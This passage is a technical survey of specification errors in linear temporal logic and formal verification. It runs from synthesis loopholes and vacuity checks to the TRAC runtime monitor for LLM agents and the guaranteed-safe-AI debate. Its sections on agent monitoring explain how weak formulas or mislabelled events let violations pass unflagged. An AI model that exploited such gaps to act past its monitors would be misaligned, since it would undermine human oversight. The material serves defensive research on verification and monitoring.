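*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers et al., 2014) gives an example with requests and grants. The environment must make infinitely many requests but may not repeat one before it receives a grant. A system that never grants anything makes it impossible for the environment to meet both conditions, and so satisfies the specification. Many tools use a stricter reading of the implication from assumptions to guarantees, under which the system fails if it violates a guarantee before the environment violates an assumption. This closes the loophole when each grant is due in the next state. If the grant is only due "eventually", the loophole stays open because there is no step at which the system has violated the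 guarantee.

Majumdar and colleagues solve the problem by requiring that, after any finite history, the environment still has some way to fulfil its assumption. Their algorithm has the same order of worst-case complexity as the usual one. In the door example, this requirement forbids the robot from shutting people out for good.

No LTL formula can express this condition. Suppose one robot blocks the door whenever somebody approaches and another never does. On a day when nobody approaches, both produce the same trace, yet only the second robot is acceptable. The intent concerns what people could have done, and a set of traces doesn't record that. Comparing trace sets works for most misformalizations, but it can't show whether a specification captures this kind of intent.

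### Robust LTL: small violations for small violations

Assumptions can also fail even when the system did nothing to cause it. Bloem and colleagues imagine an air traffic system designed assuming that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the specification allows the system to stop serving planes altogether, but an engineer would want it to keep responding, just a little more slowly.

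Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, make "a little" precise without asking the engineer for any numbers. In ordinary LTL, G p is either true or false. Robust LTL gives it one of five values, according to which of the formulas G p, F G p, G F p and F p are true:

| Behaviour of p | Value of "always p" |
|---|---|
| p always holds | 1111 |
| p fails at only finitely many moments | 0111 |
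| p holds infinitely often and fails infinitely often | 0011 |
| p holds at only finitely many moments, but at least once | 0001 |
| p never holds | 0000 |

The first value means true, and the others are increasingly serious kinds of false. An implication is fully true if its right side has at least as high a value as its left. Otherwise, the implication takes the value of its right side.

The requirement "if the robot always has a wireless signal, the operator always sees its video" can be written as G signal → G video. In ordinary LTL, this formula allows the video to stay off forever if the signal drops even once. For the formula to be fully true in robust LTL, the video must fail at only finitely many moments whenever the signal does. If the signal keeps failing and returning, the video must at least keep returning.

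These grades are coarse. Losing one moment gets the same value as losing a million, and the logic sets no limit on how long the video takes to recover. Other methods are finer but require more from the designer; for example, some compare how many times the system and the environment break their rules, so somebody has to define how to count violations. Robust LTL also takes more computation to check. The bound on the automaton's size grows with 5ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ, where n is the number of subformulas. With ten subformulas, that is a factor of nearly 10,000 in the worst case. *Being correct is not enough* (2021) identifies a fragment of the logic that allows smaller automata.

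Robust LTL grades the ways a system can violate the written formula. It is useful because it requires no other information about the intent, but for the same reason it can't detect that a formula is too weak. A system that satisfies such a formula gets the top value. If the engineer writes call → F arrive and leaves out the "always" in front, the robust version has only two possible values, and a lift that ignores later calls still gets the higher one.

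### Distances and safety margins

For continuous signals, a system can satisfy a formula by a margin, and that margin might cover an error in the formula. Suppose an engineer requires a robot to stay at least 0.5 metres from obstacles but should have required 0.6. A robot that always stays 0.7 metres away meets both requirements.

*Metrics for Signal Temporal Logic Formulae* (Madsen, Vaidyanathan et al., 2018) generalizes this idea. The distance between two signals is the largest gap between them at any moment. The directed distance from φ to ψ is the furthest that any signal satisfying φ can be from the nearest signal satisfying ψ. It is zero exactly when φ implies ψ, in which case any proof that a system satisfies φ also proves that it satisfies ψ.

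The directed distance also shows how serious it is to confuse "always" with "eventually". Suppose a signal between 0 and 1 should always stay between 0.2 and 0.4. If the formula only requires the signal to be in that range at some point, the distance to the intent is 0.6, the same as with no requirement at all.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that a signal that satisfies φ with a margin of at least ε also satisfies every formula within a distance ε of φ, where the distance is the larger of the values measured in the two directions. This is true if both formulas consist of thresholds that must all hold, as in the obstacle example, but it can fail if a formula contains an "or". Suppose a robot must stay between 0 and 10 metres along a corridor, and the engineer forgot that it must also stay below 4.95 or above 5.05 metres to keep off a cable. Any path can avoid the cable by shifting at most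 0.05 metres, so the two formulas are 0.05 metres apart. But a robot parked at 5 metres satisfies the written formula with a margin of 5 metres while standing on the cable.

The argument works in general if the distance is measured between the signals that *violate* each formula. A position on the cable is then 5 metres from the nearest violation of the written formula, and the margin no longer looks generous. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) offers another distance, based on the robustness scores of the two formulas over a chosen set of trajectories. If the scores never differ by more than ε on the trajectories the system can produce, a margin above ε carries over.

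Using any of these distances requires the intended formula, or at least a bound on how far away it is. An engineer may be able to bound the error in a threshold, for example by saying that 0.5 metres could be off by 0.1. But nobody can bound the error from a missing "always" or a forgotten cable without knowing about the mistake. Distances are easier to use between candidate translations, because both formulas are available. The system by Saha and colleagues picks the candidate closest to all the others. This helps against stray errors, but if most candidates share a mistake, the chosen one will have it too.

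### Planning with several possible formulas

If it is unclear which formula is right, a system can try to satisfy more than one. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, give the planner a finite set of LTL formulas, each with a probability of being the true specification. They define four goals for the planner:

- **Most likely:** satisfy the formula with the highest probability.
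- **Maximum coverage:** satisfy as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities.
- **Minimum regret:** maximize the total probability of the satisfied formulas.
- **Chance constrained:** keep the most likely formulas until their probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ, drop the rest, and maximize the total probability of the satisfied formulas among those kept.

The choice between maximum coverage and minimum regret matters most when the formulas conflict. In one example, two compatible formulas have probabilities of 5% and 15%, and a third, with a probability of 80%, contradicts both. Maximum coverage satisfies the first two, so it is probably wrong, while minimum regret satisfies the third. If the probabilities are right, minimum regret gives the best chance of meeting the intent, but it treats all violations as equally bad, so a 20% chance of scratching a plate counts the same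 as a 20% chance of injuring somebody.

The team tested the approach on a robot that sets a table with eight objects, three of which must be stacked in order. An algorithm had inferred 25 possible formulas from 30 demonstrations, and the true one was only the fourth most likely.

| Goal | Formulas used | Violations in 20,000 simulated runs | Different orders of placing the objects |
|---|---|---|---|
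| Most likely | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the ordering constraints, and the robot that followed it violated the true specification about half the time. Using just three formulas nearly eliminated the violations, even though the true formula was not among them. Together, the three evidently implied the missing constraint. But caution reduced variety, and the most cautious robot used fewer than a third of the 6,720 correct orders.

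This suggests a rule for translated requirements with several plausible readings. When the requirement is a guarantee, the system should satisfy all the readings at once if possible. When it is an assumption, the system should assume only that at least one reading holds. A system that satisfies every candidate guarantee meets the intent whenever the right formula is among the candidates, and this doesn't require knowing the candidates' probabilities. Conformal prediction can supply a set of candidates with a known long-run chance of containing the right one.

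The method still needs a candidate that is right, or several that jointly imply the right one. If the candidates all came from the same language model and all lack the "always", the robot can satisfy the whole set and still ignore every call after the first.

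## What happens when verified systems, including AI systems, have wrong specifications?

A verified system can still fail because its specification is wrong, an assumption about its surroundings is false, or the verification tool reported a proof that doesn't exist. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found 16 bugs in three verified systems, including some of each kind. False assumptions caused most of the bugs and often crashed the servers. The two specification bugs did no visible harm, as one would expect when a specification is too weak.

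### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

The three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, are research prototypes that keep copies of the same data consistent across several servers. The study shows where verified software fails, but it can't show how often LTL formulas are wrong, because the developers wrote their specifications in Dafny and Coq, which are far more expressive than LTL.

Each proof depends on parts that nobody has proved correct, including the specification, the tools that run the proof checker, and the "shim layer", a small amount of ordinary code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs. They read the code and specifications, and ran the servers while a program duplicated network packets and made disk operations fail. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it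 in the other two.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | When the network duplicated a packet, Chapar applied the old update again and could overwrite a newer one |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that the program had passed |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to execute the same request twice |
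| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. Most of these bugs are cases of the overly strong assumptions described in the previous section. For example, Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated over one that can lose and duplicate packets, so the guarantee didn't apply.

IronFleet's servers filtered out duplicate requests, but the specification didn't require them to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines of code, and the program still passed verification. They also combined the specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single operation could change the counter to any value. If e means "the server executes this request", the missing requirement in LTL would be G(e → X G ¬e). The common wrong answer for "exactly one state" in the human surveys also lacks this "at most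 once" condition.

IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap, and that the consistency property they set out to prove does not, as they understand it, require each request to be executed only once. If so, the specification matched their intent and was not a misformalization. But anyone who built a payment system on IronFleet and expected the proof to rule out double payments would have been just as badly misled.

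The other specification bug was a clear slip in a test program for Chapar, which was meant to check that anyone who can see a post about a photo can also see the photo. The check ran only if the post's text was "Uploaded", but it then tested whether the post was empty instead of whether the photo was missing, so it could never fail.

The tool bugs were potentially worse, because they could invalidate every proof at once. IronFleet came with incompatible library files that made its prover crash. The build tool stopped reading the prover's output before the crash message, so it accepted any program, even one that asserted "false".

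The absence of protocol bugs is good evidence that verification worked where the developers applied it. Fonseca and colleagues also examined 555 bugs reported over one year in four unverified systems, and 12 were in the protocols. They caution against comparing the totals because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users.

Two bugs out of 16 is not an error rate for specifications, because the study covered only three systems and its methods were better at finding crashes. A test can expose a crash automatically, but somebody has to find a weak specification by reading it closely or by deliberately breaking the program and checking whether it still passes verification.

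### Why silent errors leave few records

A formula that is too weak goes unnoticed and causes no harm until the system does something the formula wrongly allows. Fonseca and colleagues make the same point about verified components, which fail only if the developers make a mistake in the program and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier.

Suppose that 10% of specifications are too weak and that 5% of the programs verified against them misbehave in a way the specification fails to rule out. Then one project in ten has a faulty specification, but only one in 200 visibly fails. The other faulty specifications go unnoticed but can become dangerous later. For example, if an engineer had accidentally broken IronFleet's duplicate filter during an update, verification would still have succeeded.

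Even after a visible failure, the engineers may repair the program and record only a software bug. A company that finds an error in a confidential requirement also has little reason to publish it. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of bugs in a verified implementation. That study tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, including 11 in the verified compiler CompCert. Both studies examined software that outsiders could run and inspect. The forklift controller that stopped because of a faulty assumption is a rare published example from temporal logic. Its engineers noticed the error because the forklift stood still.

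### Temporal rules for AI agents

Companies that use AI agents have rules about the order in which things happen, such as "Do not ship the product until after payment is confirmed." Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, propose writing such rules in LTL and checking agents against them. Their system, TRAC, works like this:

1. A person or a translation program writes the rule as a formula.
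2. At each step, a labeller reads what the agent has received and produced, and decides which atomic propositions are true. The labeller can be a language model.
3. A program rewrites the formula to keep only what remains to be satisfied. For example, F(pickup ∧ X F putdown) becomes F putdown once the agent has picked something up.
4. The program reports a violation if no possible future can satisfy the formula, and success if every possible future does. Otherwise, the verdict stays open.

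The tests of TRAC used logs of agents that delivered packages, cooked meals and did science experiments in simulated environments. A small language model that only labelled events, combined with the LTL program, found violations more accurately than much larger models that judged the whole log themselves. Giving the large models the correct labels didn't reliably help, so their main difficulty was probably reasoning about time. In a separate test with artificial logs, smaller models started to fail when two related events were only about ten steps apart.

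TRAC's verdicts are provably correct if the labels are perfect, but the models labelled 98–99% of propositions correctly in the science environment, 87–99% in the kitchen and 77–79% in the delivery task. Even 98% accuracy can be too low for long logs. If errors were independent, a labeller with that accuracy judging one proposition at each of 50 steps would get them all right only 36% of the time, and one wrong label can make a log appear to violate an "always" rule. TRAC still did better than the large models even on the delivery task, so many labelling errors evidently don't affect the verdict.

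The experiments can't reveal errors in the formulas, because the team produced the reference answers by running TRAC with the same formulas and perfect labels. They had translated the kitchen and science rules into LTL by hand. If they had left out an "always", the reference answers would contain the same error, and a large model that correctly understood the English rule would be marked wrong.

One of the artificial tests shows how such a mismatch can arise. The English rule is "Whenever a square appears, a fox should not appear until a circle appears," and the formula is G(square → (¬fox U circle)). If neither a fox nor a circle ever appears after a square, most people would say that the log obeys the rule, but it violates the formula because the operator U requires a circle to appear eventually. A more precise version of the English rule states this requirement. Since more precise wording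 didn't reliably improve the models' accuracy, the ambiguity probably explains only a small part of their errors.

An obvious translation of the shipping rule is ¬ship W paid, but the first payment satisfies this formula permanently, so the agent can then ship every later order without payment. TRAC also has a version that restarts the formula after each verdict to detect repeated violations. If "paid" is true only at the moment of payment, this version restarts when the customer pays, then wrongly reports a violation when the agent ships that order. The rule works in both versions if each order has its own propositions and "paid" stays true after the payment.

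The team's main example, that a valid invoice must eventually be paid, written G(invoice → F paid), has a different problem. It sets no deadline, like the requirement that a lift eventually answer every call, so a monitor can never raise an alarm about an unpaid invoice.

TRAC can also intervene if the risk of a violation within the next three steps is too high. It estimates this risk by sampling possible continuations of the agent's behaviour. It can then choose the safest of several outputs, remind the agent of the remaining formula, or let a model that has been told only to follow the rules choose the next action. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these methods reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance.

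Intervention also makes errors in the formula more serious. An auditor using the faulty shipping rule would produce a misleading report, but a monitor that intervenes might stop the agent from sending customers what they have paid for. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that a vaguely described behaviour may be hard to express as a formula, and that overconfidence in monitoring could lead companies to deploy unsafe systems.

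### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Some researchers want to use formal specifications for much broader goals than correct shipping. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of high-risk AI systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees. Their proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
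- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or limits the probability that it doesn't.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this approach among its research directions.

The guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1% and 100 steps, this is about 90%. But this calculation doesn't account for errors in the specification, so one still has to subtract the share of runs that satisfy the specification but violate the intent.

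Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a specification by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The last column of the table below shows where the errors studied in LTL research could enter.

| Level | Specification | Possible errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – |
| 1 | People judge safety by intuition | No formula to get wrong |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | The AI misreads the text |
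| 3 | Handwritten formulas for limited properties | Wrong formula |
| 4 | Logical formulas with some concepts recognized by neural networks | Wrong formula or wrong labels |
| 5 | Parts written by AI and audited by people | Wrong translation, missed in review |
| 6 | Handwritten formulas for comprehensive safety properties | Wrong formula, or a wrong idea of what safety includes |
| 7 | A complete account of everything people might want | The same as level 6 |

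A comprehensive specification would provide more safety than a limited one if both were correct, but it is much harder to get right. A correct level 3 formula could easily be safer in practice than a faulty attempt at level 6.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications can be hard to write. Specifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, for example, would require a detailed model of the world, because the same advice can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. Developers could use a proxy that is easier to measure, but it may stop tracking harm once a capable AI optimizes for it. The specification may therefore have to be very accurate, especially for powerful systems.

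### Is the specification the hardest part?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that this approach will soon provide strong guarantees against major AI threats. Most of the argument concerns the world model. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people, for instance, might require simulating a human body over several years. But Dickson also considers specification one of the greatest challenges and expects AI to help with it much less than with proofs. It is unclear, for example, how to define misinformation when a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people.

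A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that developers can specify that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, because this concerns only the program's own behaviour. It is much harder to specify that the program never harms anything else, for example by sending innocent-looking requests that trigger an unknown bug in somebody's database. The specification would have to cover every way the rest of the world could go wrong.

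One reply from supporters of guaranteed safety is to specify narrow properties. In the same discussion, Steve Omohundro defends proofs that an attacker can't break a stated safety criterion, such as keeping cryptographic keys secret. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. The research on LTL applies most directly to such properties because they can be stated in short formulas about known events. It suggests that even specialists will sometimes get these formulas wrong, although a team working on a DNA synthesizer would presumably take more time and use better checks than the survey participants did.

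A correct narrow formula can still leave out dangers. If the synthesizer blocks only the sequences on a list of pathogens, it will make any dangerous sequence missing from that list. If it makes only sequences on an approved list, an omission blocks a harmless order instead. The second design is more conservative because omissions make the specification too strong rather than too weak, but it would also block a great deal of legitimate research.

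Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, defends conservative specifications in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). These define which states a system may enter in a particular setting, without trying to capture human preferences as a whole. A separate requirement can then state a goal that the system must reach while avoiding unsafe states. But choosing safe states conservatively doesn't prevent mistakes in the formula. Someone might write (¬unsafe) U goal, which allows the system to enter unsafe states after it has reached the goal. If the system keeps running, the right formula is probably G ¬unsafe ∧ F goal.

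Ammann also suggests verifying only that a simpler backup controller could still return the system to a safe state. This may be much easier to prove than the safety of the AI itself, but somebody still has to define which states count as safe.

The third reply is that AI can help people review specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could criticize a draft or generate cases in which two candidate specifications differ. Ammann adds that people can at least audit an explicit specification, unlike the goals a model acquires in training. But in the experiments on human review, people did poorly when they only read a specification and judged whether it was valid. Concrete cases may help more, if the AI finds the ones that matter.

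Both point out that other approaches to AI safety must also close the gap between what people want and what they specify. This is a fair defence against the charge that guaranteed safety is uniquely hard, but it doesn't show that the gap can be closed. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Zac Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that researchers will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties, and asked for a working demonstration. Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* does support using AI to build verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

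The largest test of these ideas has since moved towards verified software. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme that originally aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* (2026) asks for projects that prove that a system's behaviour is "confined to its specification". The stated reasons for the change are the rapid progress of AI and the poor prospects for agreement, not that broad specifications are impossible, but the programme now focuses on an area where specifications are comparatively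 easy to write.

Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to understand and audit. The programme is therefore developing tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Researchers have studied a similar problem in LTL, and their results could help to test such tools.

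Those studies held the sentence fixed, but when a specification concerns a broad concept such as "harm", people may disagree about the sentence itself, including how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. ARIA's programme also funds research on how the people affected could deliberate about these choices and combine their preferences. Until they settle on an answer, there is no single intended property to check a formula against.

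## Which errors can automatic checks find?

Software can find some specification errors without knowing what the author wanted. It can detect requirements that contradict themselves or each other, parts of a formula that have no effect, and guarantees that no controller could meet. Checks that use only formulas rarely expose a formula that is too weak, but checks that also use a model of the system find such formulas more often.

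| What the check needs | Check | Question |
|---|---|---|
| One formula | Satisfiability | Does at least one trace satisfy it? |
| One formula | Validity | Does every trace satisfy it? |
| One formula | Inherent vacuity | Does some part of it make no difference? |
| Several formulas | Consistency | Can one trace satisfy all of them? |
| Several formulas | Redundancy | Do the others already imply this one? |
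| A model of the system | Vacuity | Does the system satisfy an even stronger formula? |
| A model of the system | Coverage | Does the formula still hold if the system changes? |
| A split between system and environment | Realizability | Can a controller satisfy it whatever the environment does? |
| A split between system and environment | Well-separation | Can the controller make the assumptions fail? |

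### Checks on a single formula

A tool such as Spot tests satisfiability with the same automaton search it uses to compare formulas. It can test validity by running that search on the negated formula, because φ holds on every trace exactly when ¬φ holds on none. A contradiction can't be what anybody wanted, and a formula that is always true requires nothing. But most wrong formulas pass both tests. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, about two thirds of the formulas that passed still differed from the reference.

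Four of the five formulas compared at the start for "Red is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first" are wrong, but the automatic checks reject only the self-contradictory one, (¬r) U (r ∧ G ¬r). The trace {r} {} … satisfies the other four formulas, and a panel with red always on violates all five, so the three remaining wrong formulas pass the checks along with the correct one.

*A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* (Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, 2008) proposes a stricter check. It calls a formula inherently vacuous if some part of the formula can change arbitrarily without affecting its meaning. One of its examples is G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant), which has two cases for "busy" but is equivalent to G F grant.

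A simple version of the check replaces one part at a time with "true" or "false", whichever makes the whole formula harder to satisfy. The replacement is "false" if the part is under an even number of negations and "true" if the number is odd. The left side of an implication counts as negated, since p → q means ¬p ∨ q. If the new formula is equivalent to the old one, the part had no effect.

This check finds several errors that the satisfiability test misses. The first three formulas below are wrong answers for "exactly one state". The fourth is the common survey answer that *Little Tricky Logic* calls unsatisfiable, and the last is a faulty reference formula from VLTL-Bench.

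| Formula | Replacement that changes nothing | What the formula means |
|---|---|---|
| F r → G ¬r | F r by true | G ¬r |
| G(F r → X G ¬r) ∧ F r | first F r by true | r ∧ X G ¬r |
| ((¬r) U r) ∧ F(r → X G ¬r) | X G ¬r by false | F r ∧ F ¬r |
| (G r) U ¬r | G r by false | ¬r |
| photo U G F red | photo by false | G F red |

The third result shows that X G ¬r has no effect, although the author presumably wrote it to keep red off after its first appearance.

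Fisman and colleagues' framework also allows replacements that make a formula easier to satisfy. A check can use these to find that F r is superfluous in X((F r) U (G ¬r)), and that F b is superfluous in (r U b) ∧ F b, the correct answer that may hide a misconception about U.

A warning doesn't prove that the formula is wrong, however. The correct answer ((¬r) U r) ∧ G(r → X G ¬r) also triggers one, because its first half is equivalent to the simpler F r. Whether a warning appears also depends on how the author wrote the formula. G(F r → X G ¬r) ∧ F r triggers a warning, but the equivalent formula r ∧ X G ¬r does not, although both are too strong.

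Twelve wrong formulas for "r holds in exactly one state", most of them survey answers, give a rough idea of how many errors these checks find. The satisfiability test rejects two, and the vacuity checks flag four more. The other six pass, including the common wrong answer F(r ∧ X G ¬r). Formulas that are missing an "always", such as r → F b, usually pass too, because every part of the formula affects its meaning.

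The check is no harder in principle than satisfiability, because a tool only needs to test whether some trace satisfies the original formula and violates the changed one. Fisman and colleagues also prove that a formula is inherently vacuous exactly when every system that satisfies it does so vacuously, in the sense explained below. An engineer can therefore find inherent vacuity before designing the system.

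### Checks on several requirements

A set of requirements is consistent if a single trace can satisfy all of them, so a tool joins the formulas with "and" and tests satisfiability. Suppose an engineer writes four formulas for a lift:

1. Every call brings the lift eventually: G(call → F arrive).
2. The lift does not answer calls during a fire: G(fire → G ¬arrive).
3. The doors are open on arrival: G(arrive → open).
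4. The test scenario includes a call during a fire: F(fire ∧ call).

These formulas can't all be satisfied together, but the verdict alone doesn't show which ones conflict. *Enumerating Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf formulas* (2024) defines a minimal unsatisfiable core as a contradictory subset that becomes satisfiable if any one of its formulas is removed. To find one, a program can remove each formula in turn and leave it out if the rest still contradict each other. Here it discards the third formula and keeps the other three. Computing one core takes only polynomial space, but a specification can have exponentially many cores, so repairing one conflict may leave others.

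A core can also point to a bad translation. In the *LTLGuard* test where a model mistranslated "no request shall be granted" as G ¬request, the core contains only this formula and F request. The English sentences they came from don't conflict, so a person who compares the core with those sentences can see that one translation is wrong.

*LTLGuard* also returns the core to the language model, which then tries to resolve the conflict. This is riskier because the core doesn't show which formula is wrong, so the model could restore consistency by weakening the correct one.

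A requirement is redundant if every trace that satisfies all the others also satisfies it. Suppose one requirement is that red is on in exactly one state, and another is that red is on in the first state. If the engineer translates the first as r ∧ X G ¬r, the second becomes redundant, although the first requirement, as stated in English, doesn't imply it. This unexpected redundancy shows that the first formula is too strong. Often, though, a redundant requirement is a harmless restatement.

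Neither check is likely to expose a requirement that is too weak, since weakening a formula never creates a contradiction. Fisman and colleagues mention a different analysis that measures how far a set of formulas determines the exact behaviour of each signal. It could flag call → F arrive, which doesn't constrain the response to later calls. But good specifications leave many details open on purpose, so an engineer would have to sort the intended gaps from the mistakes.

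### Vacuity in a particular system

A system in which no request ever occurs satisfies G(request → F grant). The model checker reports success, but the result doesn't show how the system would handle a request.

A vacuity check replaces parts of the formula as described above, then runs the model checker on each new formula. "Grant" is under no negation, so it becomes "false". "Request" is on the left of an implication, so it becomes "true".

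| Replacement | New formula | A system that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| grant by false | G ¬request | never has a request |
| request by true | G F grant | keeps granting whether or not anybody asks |

If the system satisfies either formula, it satisfies the original vacuously. A system that satisfies the second formula may still be correct, for example if it gives each user a turn in a fixed order.

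One replacement per part is enough if making the part true more often can push the formula's verdict in only one direction. "True" and "false" are then the extreme cases, and a system that passes with the harder of the two passes with anything else in that place. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) shows that, under this condition, the check reduces to ordinary model checking. In (¬r) U (r ∧ X G ¬r), making r true can help or hurt, so neither value is hardest for r as a whole. A tool can instead replace each occurrence of r separately, or replace them all with a new proposition that may take any value at any moment.

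With a model of the system, a vacuity check can also find a missing "always". Suppose the engineer writes request → F grant, and the system starts idle, so no request can arrive in the first state. Replacing "grant" with "false" gives ¬request, which the system still satisfies. The tool therefore reports a vacuous pass, even if requests arrive constantly from the second state onward. If a request can arrive in the first state, the check may miss the error.

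The vacuity check doesn't catch the misplaced negation in the robot tutorial's formula, ¬G epoxy. Replacing "epoxy" with "true" gives a contradiction, which the robot can't satisfy, so its pass on the original formula doesn't count as vacuous.

### What vacuity checks have found

The best-known figure comes from Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM, whom Ball and Kupferman's *Vacuity in Testing* quotes. They report that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment. This makes the check very worthwhile, but the 20% figure does not measure how many formulas were wrong, because a faulty design can make a correct formula pass vacuously and a wrong formula can pass without being vacuous.

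Beer's method changed only one part of each formula. Purandare and Somenzi (2002), in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, replaced every atomic part separately, using computation tree logic. They tested a circuit that multiplies numbers, with a requirement that valid inputs lead to a valid output. Of 24 replacements, 20 still passed. Examining these revealed three things:

- The model of the environment didn't set one of the circuit's inputs.
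- An overflow could make the most significant bit of the exponent wrong.
- The output was always valid, so the requirement didn't need its condition about the inputs.

The first two are faults in the model and the circuit. The third shows that the engineer could have written a stronger requirement. The older method had reported no problems on similar formulas for the same circuit.

In a second circuit, which averages the smallest and largest numbers in a stream, the check found no faults but suggested stronger requirements. In a third example, about philosophers who share chopsticks, the check reported only that a condition about their states could be simpler. The simpler condition was equivalent to the original, so the change would not have improved the verification.

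Purandare and Somenzi call the ratio of useful results to noise "quite good". They also found that the thorough check added little computing time, because the tool could share work between the original formula and its variants. But their case studies don't measure how many faulty specifications the check would miss.

Vacuous passes also occur in testing. If no test in a suite sends a request, every test satisfies G(request → F grant). Ball and Kupferman call this weak vacuity when it depends on the chosen tests, and strong vacuity when it holds for the system as a whole. Weak vacuity may only mean the engineer needs more tests. Similarly, if a monitor has raised no alarm because the condition that triggers the requirement has not occurred yet, it may only need to run longer.

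### Coverage: changing the system

A vacuity check changes the formula and keeps the system, while a coverage check changes the system and keeps the formula. In the early version of coverage that Ball and Kupferman describe, a tool changes the value of one variable in one state of the model. If the specification then fails, it covers that state. If it still holds, the specification doesn't constrain that variable in that state, at least not on its own. Later versions make other changes, such as disabling a branch of the program.

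Suppose a panel always produces the trace {} {r} {} {} …, which has red on in exactly one state. The table shows what happens if red changes in one of the first three states.

| Formula | Red also on in state 1 | Red off in state 2 | Red also on in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (¬r) U (r ∧ X G ¬r), the right one | fails | fails | fails |
| F(r ∧ X G ¬r) | passes | fails | passes |
| G(r → X G ¬r) | fails | passes | fails |
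| F r ∧ (r → X G ¬r) | fails | fails | passes |
| X((F r) U (G ¬r)) | passes | passes | passes |

All five formulas hold for the original panel. Changing the panel separates the right formula from the weak ones and shows what each wrong formula omits. F(r ∧ X G ¬r) allows extra red states, and G(r → X G ¬r) allows a panel that never lights up.

Coverage would also expose the mistake in ¬G epoxy, because the formula still holds if an engineer changes the route so that the robot crosses the epoxy once. Fonseca and colleagues did a similar check by hand when they disabled IronFleet's duplicate filter.

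The method alone can't establish whether a pass is a mistake. If the panel lit red in the third state instead of the second, the right formula would still hold, as it should. A tool could generate thousands of such changes for a large system, but a person would have to judge which ones the specification should forbid.

Neither IBM's 20% nor the 20 of 24 replacements measures the share of real specification errors that coverage detects, because both count passes of altered formulas. A proper test would start with formulas known to be wrong, such as the survey answers, and realistic systems that satisfy them. The table above shows a very small test of this kind under favourable conditions, since the panel is simple and the changes are well chosen.

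### Realizability and well-separation

A specification is consistent if at least one trace satisfies it, but the environment may not produce the inputs that trace needs. Without the fourth formula, the lift requirements are consistent because a trace with no fire satisfies the rest. But the lift doesn't control fires or calls. If a fire and a call happen at once, the first formula requires the lift to arrive and the second forbids it, so no controller can satisfy the specification.

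A realizability check treats the problem as a game in which the environment chooses "fire" and "call" and the lift chooses "arrive" and "open". The specification is realizable if the lift has a winning strategy. Otherwise, the specification has an unrealizable core, which is a smallest set of guarantees that no controller can meet. Here, the core contains the first two formulas but not the one about doors.

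The core reveals two mistakes. The inner "always" in G(fire → G ¬arrive) puts the lift out of service forever after one fire, which is more than the sentence requires. Removing it gives G(fire → ¬arrive), but the specification is still unrealizable because the environment can make a call and keep the fire burning forever. The engineer also has to assume that every fire ends, written G F ¬fire. The lift can then wait and arrive when there is no fire, provided the controller knows about the fire before it moves.

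Realizability is much harder to check than satisfiability. Fisman and colleagues give a doubly exponential upper bound on the time needed to check it for full LTL. They also note that realizability was the only sanity check in use for systems that interact with an environment, and they extend inherent vacuity to such systems with the same worst-case complexity.

Weakening a guarantee never makes it unrealizable, because a controller that meets the stronger version also meets the weaker one. A guarantee that is missing an "always" therefore passes a realizability check whenever the correct guarantee would.

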